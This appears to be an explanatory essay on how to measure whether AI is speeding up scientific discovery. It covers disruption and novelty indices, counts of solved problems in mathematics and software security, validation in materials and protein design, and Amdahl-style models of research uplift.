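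Li and colleagues found 2,461 works that existed in two versions, such as a conference paper with 11 references that became a journal article with 47. When the later version drew on a more unusual mix of sources, its disruption score tended to be lower. They take this to mean that combining ideas makes a paper less likely to replace any one of them. But the two versions report largely the same work, so the result suggests that the score depends on the reference list as well as the discovery.

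Wu and colleagues' main evidence for a real decline is an inventory of 105 studies, most of which found one. Twenty of the studies use the same database, Microsoft Academic Graph, and many use the same formula, so they are not 105 independent tests. Studies that don't rely on citations are more persuasive. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines among car models and recordings of Brazilian forró music.

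Several of the inventory's exceptions involve AI. Disruption scores rose in AI research after 2014 and in economics papers related to machine learning after 2010, although they fell for AI patents. Wu and colleagues argue that an artefact wouldn't produce such a varied pattern. That is reasonable, but a young field has fewer standard works to cite, which could raise its scores even if its papers are no more original.

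### Does a high score mean a breakthrough?

Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, think the dispute over trends misses a more basic problem. Researchers cite papers for many reasons, including to persuade readers and to signal allegiance, so a change in citation patterns is only a bibliographic change until someone shows that it reflects something more. Larrègue and Gingras point out that a paper with three citations scores 0.33 if two of the citing papers cite none of its references and the third cites at least one. That score would pass Li and colleagues' cut-off for highly disruptive work.

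Larrègue and Gingras also reanalysed national data from a 2026 paper in *Science* that linked disruption to the age of researchers. The countries with the largest shares of papers scoring above zero were Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%). China came 66th, with 26.9%. The ten highest-ranked countries published an average of 1,836 papers each, compared with 27,196 for the ten lowest. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that high scores may reflect small research systems whose authors cite local work instead of the international literature.

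This is a strong argument against using the index to rank countries or to average over large numbers of rarely cited papers. But there is some evidence that the index works for well-known papers within one field. In a 2019 survey that Li and colleagues reanalysed, 20 researchers named 190 papers that had either disrupted their field or developed existing ideas. The papers they named as disruptive had an average score of 0.21, and the others averaged −0.011.

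Li and colleagues summarise the match with an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.83. If someone picks one paper at random from each group, the one that the experts called disruptive has the higher score 83% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, and a perfect measure would give 100%. However, the experts were naming clear cases from memory, after reading definitions close to the idea behind the index. Ordinary papers are probably harder to tell apart.

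An AUC of 0.83 is also less useful for finding rare breakthroughs than it sounds. It roughly corresponds to a cut-off that catches 75% of breakthroughs and wrongly includes 25% of other papers. If 100 of 100,000 papers are breakthroughs, this cut-off selects 75 of them along with 24,975 other papers. A higher cut-off would increase the proportion of breakthroughs among the selected papers but miss more breakthroughs.

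Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, argue that the disruption index mixes two kinds of success. They classify each paper that cites the focal paper by what else it cites. A citing paper that mostly cites other work building on the focal paper is using the focal paper as a foundation. A citing paper that cites neither the focal paper's references nor other papers that cite the focal paper is probably using it as a self-contained component, such as software, a dataset or a method, which Fang and Evans call "generalization". The foundation index and the generalization index are the shares of a paper's citations of each kind. A third index covers papers that later authors cite mostly alongside older work.

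A citation counts as disruptive when the citing paper cites the focal paper but none of its references, and 73.96% of these citations turned out to be generalizing. For example, a biologist who cites a statistics package but none of the mathematics behind it raises the package's disruption score without abandoning any earlier theory. The foundation index identified Nobel-winning papers better than the disruption index did, which suggests that it is useful to separate generalizing citations from other disruptive ones.

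It also leads to a different history. The average foundation index fell from 0.059 in 1950 to 0.025 in 1990. The generalization index fell over the same period but then rose from 0.218 in 1991 to 0.382 in 2024. Fang and Evans conclude that innovation has moved from within fields to between them. But reviews and software also score highly on generalization, so the rise may be partly due to researchers publishing more of them. In October 2026, Curry's *Meta Morsels 3* described the dispute over the disruption index as not yet fully resolved, with a possible compromise emerging.

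### Novelty scores and papers that use AI

Novelty scores don't require anyone to displace anything. The most common kind looks for unusual combinations of sources. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, it compares how often papers cite the two together with how often they would by chance:

z = (observed − expected) ÷ standard deviation

If chance alone would produce 100 joint citations, with a standard deviation of 10, and a pair has only 70, its z-score is −3, so the pair is unusual. Li and colleagues score a paper by the 10th percentile of its pairs' z-scores, so a few unusual pairs are enough to make it novel. Another kind of score depends on whether a paper introduces a phrase that no earlier paper used and at least one later paper repeats.

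Li and colleagues found that novelty and disruption scores were negatively correlated across 41 million papers, in every broad area and period they examined. For example, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers cites standard works of logic and looks conventional by the novelty score, but its disruption score is 0.71. The number of highly novel papers has grown rapidly since 1965, while the number of highly disruptive ones has not.

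*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compares the novelty scores of 697,551 papers that used AI with those of 430,165 that didn't, all from 2004 to 2024. It divides the AI papers into those that apply an existing AI model as a tool, those that adapt a model to a problem in their field, and "foundational" papers that develop new AI methods. The table gives the difference from papers without AI in percentage points, adjusted for field, year, team size and other factors.

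| Type of AI use | In the top 10% for unusual combinations | Introduces a new phrase | In the top 10% for citations over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | +19.1 | +2.3 | +8.7 |
| Adaptation | +12.0 | +10.2 | +11.6 |
| Foundational | +10.3 | +7.3 | +8.6 |

Ding and colleagues define creativity as novelty combined with impact. They rank papers by novelty and by citations, average the two ranks, and call the top tenth highly creative. In their abstract, they report that AI papers are 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be highly creative. The range in the results tables is slightly wider, from 4.8 to 11.6 points, depending on the novelty score and on whether citations are counted over three or ten years. When novelty is measured by unusual combinations, tool papers have the largest advantage, at 12.6 points with citations counted over three years. When it is measured by new phrases,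 their advantage is only 3.3 points, compared with 10.1 for papers that adapt a model.

Much of the advantage for tool papers may come from how the score works. A paper that applies an image-recognition model to cells has to cite both computer science and cell biology journals, which are rarely cited together. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could be "partly (perhaps even largely) mechanical". New phrases are better evidence because using a tool from another field doesn't require new vocabulary. But before adjustment, AI papers introduced a new phrase slightly less often than other papers (20.6% against 22.4%), so the new-phrase result depends on the adjustments.

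Papers that used AI may have scored higher on the citation half of the creativity score because AI was a fashionable subject for much of the period. High scores for individual papers also don't mean that the literature as a whole is more varied. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics, which can happen even if each paper combines unusual sources, as long as many papers make the same combination.

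Ding and colleagues measured AI use only where it was part of a paper's method. They could not tell whether authors had used a chatbot to write the text or suggest the idea, so their results provide little evidence about the tools behind the surge of papers in 2026.

### Why the scores can't yet settle AI's effect

With the usual five-year window, a paper published in January 2026 won't have a complete disruption score until January 2031. In December 2026, complete scores exist only for papers published by December 2021, nearly a year before ChatGPT was released. Trends in complete scores therefore can't yet reflect discoveries made with chatbots or with the AI agents of 2026.

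A citation window as short as two years would miss much of the attention disruptive papers receive, because it often comes late. Li and colleagues compared highly disruptive papers with highly novel ones and found that the disruptive papers more often had a long quiet period before a surge of citations.

AI can still alter the scores of papers written without it by influencing the people who cite them. The five-year window for a 2021 paper extends into 2026, when many citing authors use AI to search the literature and draft their reference lists. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who used LLMs cited a more varied set of earlier work. Scores will rise if these sources replace the standard ones, but fall if authors add them to the standard ones, because more papers will then cite both the focal paper and its references. In the worked example, if three of the five papers citing both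 dropped the older work, the groups would change to 13, 2 and 5, and the score would rise from 0.25 to 0.55.

Researchers could detect this by comparing the citations that papers published before 2022 received before and after LLM use spread. The papers can't have changed, so a sudden shift in whether later papers cite them alone or with their references would suggest a change in citing habits. Without such a check, a change in the index's slope around 2023 would be very hard to interpret.

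Other measures try not to rely on citations to the focal paper. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (Lockhart, Sourati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called "prescience", which uses a model of the literature to estimate how surprising a paper's combination of keywords or journals is at different times. A paper is prescient if its combination was surprising when it appeared but became routine within a few years. The score still can't be computed until years after publication, and AI could distort it too. If many authors use AI to write papers on the same popular topic, the first papers on that topic will look prescient even if the topic leads to no validated discoveries.

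## Counts of validated discoveries

Disruption scores take years to settle, but a solved problem can be counted as soon as someone has checked the solution. Counting checked solutions is also the most direct way to estimate a discovery rate. Before the results come in, the person counting chooses a list of open problems, or a record to track, such as the fastest time for a computing task. They then state what qualifies as a solution, date each one, and look for a change in the slope of the running total. Any of these steps can create or hide such a change.

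### Choosing a list and keeping it

The most famous lists are too short to show a trend. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* tracked conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and found that the time to proof fits an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years:

share still unsolved after t years = 0.5^(t/100)

On this curve, mathematicians solve about 0.7% of the remaining problems each year. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. The curve predicts a little over one solution by mid-2026, and mathematicians had solved one by then. If AI doubled the solution rate for the other six, it would take about 34 years to produce one more solution than the current rate would. AI Impacts warns that biases probably distort its estimate. For example, some conjectures became famous because nobody could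 prove them for a long time, which would make the half-life look too long.

Longer lists of problems can show a trend, but the problems on them vary widely in importance. The Erdős list had 1,179 conjectures, ranging from minor curiosities to central questions, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*. A running total counts them all equally.

Epoch AI tried to avoid this when it built a list of open problems for testing AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, contributors rate how notable a solution would be. They also estimate how many mathematicians have seriously tried to solve the problem, and how long the best-placed person would need for an even chance of solving it. The list had 50 problems by the end of July 2026. AI had solved three of them by August, mostly less interesting ones, according to a comment on the newsletter Understanding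 AI.

The definition of "solved by AI" also affects the count. Epoch AI requires that AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas, and it did not count one solution whose authors could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. That rule is sensible for testing what AI can do alone, but counting every solution, whoever found it, is better for measuring acceleration because AI may also help people solve problems faster.

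Discoveries are hard to date because a database may record a solution long after someone found it. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, 111 Erdős problems changed from "open" to "solved" on the website that tracks them, but Quanta Magazine (2026) notes that some of the solutions were years old. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, warns against using these changes to date the solutions. If AI helps people find forgotten solutions in old papers, the number of status changes rises without any new discoveries.

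A fixed list also runs out, and people tend to solve the easier problems first. Suppose an AI system can solve 30% of the remaining problems on a list of 100 in each half-year. It would solve 30, then 21, then about 15, so the discovery rate would fall even though the system stayed just as capable. Adding new problems can offset this only if they are comparable to the old ones. The mathematician Tao (2026) compares the shortage of useful problems to a shortage of drinking water in a place surrounded by ocean. Anyone can invent open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most would teach mathematicians nothing.

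### METR's survey of public records

For its August 2026 survey, METR applied this method to all the public series it could find. AI agents collected and analysed the data. METR audited their work but says mistakes probably remain.

The sharpest rise was in software security. Developers usually confirm a reported flaw before they fix it, so these counts are close to counts of validated discoveries. The table compares four projects, and its fourth column scales the 2026 figures up to a full year.

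| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times | 46% |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times | 42% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 2.5 times | 1.3% |

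People affiliated with AI security firms reported another nine flaws in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, but METR couldn't confirm how they had found them. Many reports leave out how a flaw was found, so the low shares for Firefox and Microsoft may understate AI's role in the rise. In July, Microsoft told customers to expect more security updates as AI helps defenders find more problems.

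Two databases that cover many projects show the same pattern. By early August, the US National Vulnerability Database had matched its 2025 total, and Google's database of flaws in open-source software had passed its 2025 total. Part of the increase may be temporary, since AI can clear the backlog of undiscovered flaws in old code only once.

The number of exploited flaws rose far less. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and in August it was on track for only a modest increase over 2025. In VulnCheck's figures, catalogued flaws grew by 45% and exploited ones by 10%, so the number of exploited flaws per catalogued flaw fell by about a quarter. There could be a delay before exploitation shows up in the data, or the additional flaws could be less useful to attackers. Defenders may also be fixing flaws before anyone exploits them, in which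 case slow growth in exploited flaws is a sign of success.

METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated, but the evidence from fixed lists was thin.

| List | Entries | Dated solutions before 2026 | Solutions in 2026, to August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems (1900) | 28 | 12 | 0 |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Smale's problems (1998) | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| The Open Problems Project, in computational geometry | 78 | 17 | 0 |
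| Ben Green's open problems (since 2018) | 101 | 13 | 3 |

The entry from Smale's list was the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude Fable disproved in three or more dimensions. OpenAI's Astra model answered half of Green's Problem 100, which the table counts as a whole solution. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro solved another of Green's problems, and three mathematicians solved a third. Green's list had averaged just under two solutions a year, so the chance of three or more in eight months without any acceleration would be about one in eight. On the Open Problems Project, 13 of the 17 solutions came by 2010, and the pace has been slower since.

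The Erdős problems showed the strongest sign of a rise, with a burst of AI solutions in 2026. METR dated each solution by the year of the paper cited on Bloom's site, and considers the result very weak evidence. METR also collected data on mathematical bounds, such as how densely spheres can pack, but didn't draw conclusions from that data.

Optimization means making a procedure faster or its result better. METR examined seven series and found no clear slope break in any of them. Two are contests in training AI models quickly:

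- In the nanoGPT contest, people compete to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy in as little time as possible on fixed hardware. Progress was slow from January to August 2025 and regular after that. Five contributions credited to AI account for a fairly small share of the total gain.
- In the CIFAR-10 contest, the goal is to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on a single chip. An AI system built by the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which isn't unusually large by the contest's past standards.

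The baseline rate of progress here is high. METR cites an estimate that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. A modest contribution from AI would be hard to see against that trend.

Of the other five series, the chess program Stockfish kept improving at its usual pace. MIPLIB, a library of hard scheduling and planning problems, had its largest waves of improvement in 2019 and 2020. The remaining three had no new entries from 2026. The Hutter Prize for text compression was last won in 2023, and the best bound on the number of operations needed to multiply large matrices dated from 2024. The company Gurobi publishes the speed of its optimization software once a year, most recently for 2025. So the finding of no acceleration rests mainly on four of the seven series.

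In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported that a simple model had improved on the best known answers to all five optimization problems they tried, at trivial cost. METR still finds the result puzzling.

### Why some fields sped up more than others

METR offers four possible explanations for the differences between fields. People may have spent more on running AI in some fields than in others. In April, for example, Anthropic announced up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing security flaws. Some problems may also be harder for language models, either by nature or because companies train them less on such tasks. Companies may also keep results secret. METR thinks this is most plausible for better methods of building AI, so faster progress inside AI companies may not appear in public records. Finally, some fields may have poor data, which tends to make any rise look smaller.

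More spending on computing, better models and changes in disclosure can each raise the count of discoveries, and events in the autumn made these overlapping explanations harder to separate. Two months after METR found only a probable rise in mathematics, OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. The company had used a lot of computing power, had a better model than the public did, and chose when to publish, so all three changed together. A chart by publication date would put all these results on a single day, even though some of the manuscripts are dated weeks earlier.

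### OpenAI's 372 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The number of problems attempted is valuable because success rates are often missing. The August comment on Understanding AI included a guess that OpenAI's earlier results represented at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures the company had tried.

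*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a percentage breakdown of the release, from which the numbers in the table are derived. Lean is a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every logical step.

| Stage | Problems | Share of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | about 4,000 | 100% |
| Solved or advanced | 372 | 9.3% |
| Solved in full | about 234 | 5.9% |
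| Complete Lean certificate | about 156 | 3.9% |

The last row may include special cases of a problem as well as full solutions, so it isn't strictly a subset of the row above. Counting manuscripts gives 722, while counting results with a certificate gives about 156. Both counts are correct, but the second is closer to a count of validated discoveries. Even those results needed more checking by people, because Leech and colleagues point out that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems.

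Counting failed attempts also raises the estimated cost of each solution. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each full solution cost about $1,700 to $17,000. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary for the months or years such problems can take.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Another 14 proofs needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for mathematics at this level.

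Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but an error in one result can invalidate others that depend on it. The release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof depends on two other new results in the release. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, there would be an 86% chance that all three were right.

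The results also vary in importance. Leech and colleagues judge at least three to be of the highest theoretical interest, and 90 of the problems are on ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a list of the most important open problems made by having language models compare problems in pairs. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, calls the contributions groundbreaking but says that the release made "barely a dent" on the central questions of the Langlands program, a large effort to connect number theory with other parts of mathematics. Calegari also calls the papers terribly written.

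### The Riemann hypothesis and the December count

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with internal Claude models. The hypothesis says where the zeros of a particular function lie, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It had been open since 1859 and was probably the most famous problem in mathematics. In August, Claude had only made progress on a related problem, as Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

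The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day:

1. They confirmed that the formal statement matches the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. Experts had already vetted this statement because it belongs to Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics.
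2. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The fourth check matters because proof checkers can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models had helped people find a spate of them in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers during 2026. In response, Breitner built a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, and the volunteers used it to check the Riemann proof.

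Checking a proof written in prose is less predictable. On the same day, another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

For a count of solved problems, however, the proof is a single event. It adds one solution to each of three lists in METR's survey (Hilbert's, Smale's and the Millennium problems), so adding the lists together would count it three times. The November theorem also implies a result proved in the October release, that the same function has no zeros in part of the region where they might have been. A count would list both as discoveries, although the October result had been the best known for only about six weeks.

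In December, djbinder (2026) published a broader count, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. It found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. The recent pace is therefore at least about 70 times the earlier average. Neither chance nor a slightly different choice of problems could plausibly explain a difference that large.

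Mentions in papers are a reasonable guide to what mathematicians care about, and anyone can recount them, unlike a language model's judgements. But old problems and those in large fields tend to get more mentions, and a problem that many authors cite in passing can outrank a deeper one. The count also treats a disproof the same as a proof, although a counterexample can be less informative than a general argument. This matters little here because counterexamples made up only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in the October release (78 of 372).

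The discovery rate in mathematics clearly rose in 2026, but six months is too short to tell whether this is a lasting acceleration or the clearing of a backlog. Of the 100 problems, 68 remain. If AI keeps solving 32% of the remaining problems every six months, the next count will be about 22, and a chart of raw counts would show a slowdown. The share of remaining problems solved in each period is a better measure, though it also falls if the remaining problems are harder.

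### Solved problems and understanding

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal objected to any use of such counts to measure progress. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can solve major problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to require new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn them from a textbook. If AI produces solutions faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems goes up without the understanding that used to come with it.

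Kusumegi and colleagues found that complex prose lost its value as a sign of a good paper in much the same way. The Riemann proof is an extreme case of the problem in mathematics. It came without a paper that people could read, and written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that the standard of understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and no one person can absorb the full classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is spread over thousands of pages. On this view, building on a machine-checked proof is just another step in that change. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher, agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities and journals have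 rewarded output for decades, so it would be odd to blame machines for becoming good at producing it.

Neither reply shows that solving problems still brings as much understanding as it used to. But some evidence suggests that AI proofs contain ideas people can use. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer reports finding one of his own favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two largely unrelated problems, and calls the solutions "deeply creative". Sahai (2026), in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, says that AI systems are already producing beautiful new ideas as well as carrying out arguments that experts would recognise.

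Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 would find new things to do with them, some practical. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion".

The medallists' objection therefore limits what we can conclude from the finding that people and AI are solving problems faster, but doesn't change the finding itself. One way to test whether understanding is keeping up would be to count how often later proofs reuse methods from AI solutions, including proofs by people who had no part in the originals. Four other papers in OpenAI's release already cite its result on the Riemann zeta function, but the same model produced them.

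### Where checking is slow

In materials science and biology, someone has to make the material or protein and measure it to confirm a discovery. This is slower than checking a result with a program, so the number of predictions can far exceed the number of validated results.

Google DeepMind's GNoME project is the best-known example. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) used neural networks to predict 2.2 million crystal structures that appeared more stable than known alternatives. About 381,000 of these still appeared stable when compared with the other predicted structures. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the 381,000.

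Those 736 suggest that at least some of GNoME's predictions are sound, but they aren't discoveries made with GNoME, since the laboratories didn't need its predictions. They are about 0.2% of the 381,000, but this isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists, reviewed the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at the same time.

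Even after a physical test, the count of discoveries can remain in dispute if people disagree about how to interpret the results. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, mixed and heated powders and used software to identify the products from the way they scattered X-rays. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

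*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the data behind the 41 discoveries that the robotic lab reported from 17 days of work, and concluded that none of the materials were new. The predictions had assumed that different metal atoms occupy separate, regular positions in the crystal. In about two-thirds of the claimed successes, the atoms were probably mixed at random across the same positions, and chemists already knew those mixed versions. The dispute is mainly about what the robot made and whether it was new, not about whether it can run experiments with little help.

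Protein design has a clearer test. A common goal is a "binder", a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as part of a virus. Researchers generate many designs on a computer, filter them with a second model, make a few and measure whether they attach. The hit rate is the share of tested proteins that attach.

Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, tested 95 designs for each of five targets and reported an overall hit rate of 19%, about a hundred times that of the group's earlier method on the same targets. Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, reported hit rates between 10% and 100% depending on the target, averaging 46%.

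The hundredfold rise in the hit rate cut the laboratory work per binder from about 500 tests to about five. The newer method can still find fewer binders in total, because the earlier one involved testing tens of thousands of designs per target. At a hit rate of 0.2%, 50,000 designs would give 100 binders, while 95 designs at 19% give 18. The higher hit rate increases the discovery rate only if laboratories use the time they save to work on more targets.

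The number of hits also depends on the threshold researchers set. Watson and colleagues first screened their designs at one high concentration, at which even a weak binder can count as a hit. A protein that passes may still bind too weakly to be useful, bind to other molecules as well, or have no effect on the disease. Testing for each of these problems shrinks the count further, well before any drug trial. Hit rates from different papers are hard to compare because each group chooses its own targets, and some targets are much easier than others. Measuring a trend would require testing new methods every year on the same targets at the same threshold.

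## Time from question to result

Better protein designs reduce the number of laboratory tests per success, but each test takes as long as before. A field can therefore make more discoveries a year while people wait just as long for the answer to any one question. Measuring that wait is harder than counting results because its length depends on which events are treated as the start and the end.

### Tasks, projects and accepted results

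A claim that AI saves time may refer to the hours someone works on a task, the length of a whole project, or the years between a first finding and its acceptance. Most of the evidence is about tasks. Anthropic estimated from 100,000 conversations that people finished tasks that would take about 90 minutes roughly 80% faster with Claude, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Real-World Data Shows Claude Boosting Productivity, Anthropic Says*. If that means 80% less time, a 90-minute task took 18 minutes.

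Failures can greatly reduce the time AI saves on a task. The Decoder reported that Anthropic halved its forecasts of productivity gains after accounting for Claude's failure rates. Suppose a task takes 90 minutes by hand and 18 minutes with AI, but the AI attempt fails 30% of the time and the person then does the task by hand. The average time is 18 + 0.3 × 90 = 45 minutes, so the saving is 50% instead of 80%.

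Saving time on one task may not shorten the whole project. Suppose a biologist grows cells for six weeks and spends two of those weeks writing a program to analyse them. An AI agent that writes the program in a day saves nearly two weeks of work, but the analysis still can't start until the cells are ready. The biologist can use the free time to start a second project, which raises output but doesn't finish the first any sooner.

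Acceptance takes additional time, because other people have to review the result, repeat it or test it on patients. If a project takes one year and acceptance takes four more, halving the length of the project cuts the total from 5 years to 4.5, so the accepted result arrives only 1.11 times as fast.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made an argument about computers with many processors that applies to any series of steps. Call the original length of a project 1, and suppose AI makes a share p of it s times faster. That share now takes p ÷ s, and the rest still takes 1 − p, so:

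speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes 40 days of that work ten times faster. That work now takes 4 days and the rest still takes 60, so the project takes 64 days and runs 1.56 times as fast (100 ÷ 64). Even if the AI part took no time, the project would still take 60 days, so the speed-up can never exceed about 1.67 times.

| Share of the project that AI speeds up | That share 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
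|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |

If AI makes 40% of a 100-day project 10 times faster, the project takes 64 days, and the AI-assisted part takes only 4 of them. Making that part 100 times faster would save less than 4 more days. Extending AI to more of the work would save much more time.

The law assumes that AI creates no new work. If someone has to spend 10 days checking what the AI did, the project takes 74 days and the speed-up falls to 1.35. The time spent checking can grow quickly when agents produce a lot. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's staff, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

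It also assumes that the slow part stays the same size, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose a chemist has 100 candidate molecules, only one of which works, and tests them one at a time. In random order, finding the right one takes 50.5 tests on average. If an AI model reliably ranks that molecule somewhere in the top ten, the average falls to 5.5. The testing stage becomes about nine times shorter, even though each test takes as long as before.

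### Weak links

Amdahl's law treats the steps as fixed in proportion, but researchers can often do more of one kind of work to make up for less of another. A chemist with cheap simulations may run more of them and do fewer experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when the proportions are fixed and rises as one kind of work replaces another more easily. METR (2026) uses it to convert faster coding into researcher uplift:

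U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here U is the uplift, β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, and g is how many times faster AI makes the coding. The formula assumes that researchers divide their time optimally, and it reduces to Amdahl's law when σ is 0. It works for any task that AI speeds up. The table applies it to the earlier example, in which the task takes 40% of the time.

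| Elasticity | Uplift if the task is 10 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.89 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 2.51 | None |

Much of the disagreement about how far AI can speed up research is therefore about σ. If σ is below 1, the slowest tasks, which economists call "weak links", eventually limit the speedup. If σ is 1 or above, a big enough improvement in some tasks can make up for no improvement in the others.

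Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) apply this idea to the whole economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model, machines gradually take over tasks in the production of both goods and ideas, with an elasticity below 1. Each task they take over raises the limit that the remaining tasks impose, so growth accelerates, but slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. They calibrate the model to past automation, so the forecast would be too low if AI takes over the remaining tasks much faster than earlier machines did.

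In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model research specifically. They divide it into stages and treat AI mainly as a better way to search large numbers of combinations, as in the example of the 100 molecules. The gains vary by stage and field. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is a strong aid to design, while tools for generating questions help in subtler ways. Biology has plenty of data to search, but physics has few of the anomalies that lead to new theories.

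Their model also distinguishes scientists who are expert in using AI from those who aren't, and better AI raises productivity more when experts make up a larger share. The benefits of better AI may therefore arrive slowly, as people learn to use it. Agrawal and colleagues treat human judgement as indispensable, especially where data are sparse, so they assume that it is a weak link. That assumption already looks doubtful in parts of mathematics, where OpenAI's model fully solved more than 200 open problems in October.

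### What scientists report

The broadest study of these effects is *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), which Google and MIT published in September. It combGines 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, a list of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them just under seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research.

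Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week, while doing the same work, is a speed-up of about 1.21. Time spent checking AI's output may reduce it. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that nine in ten of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. If the seven hours don't already account for checking, losing a quarter of them lowers the speed-up to 1.15.

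Of the 637 scientists in the survey, 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter were held up mainly by physical experiments or data collection. In the physical sciences and engineering, the share was about a third.

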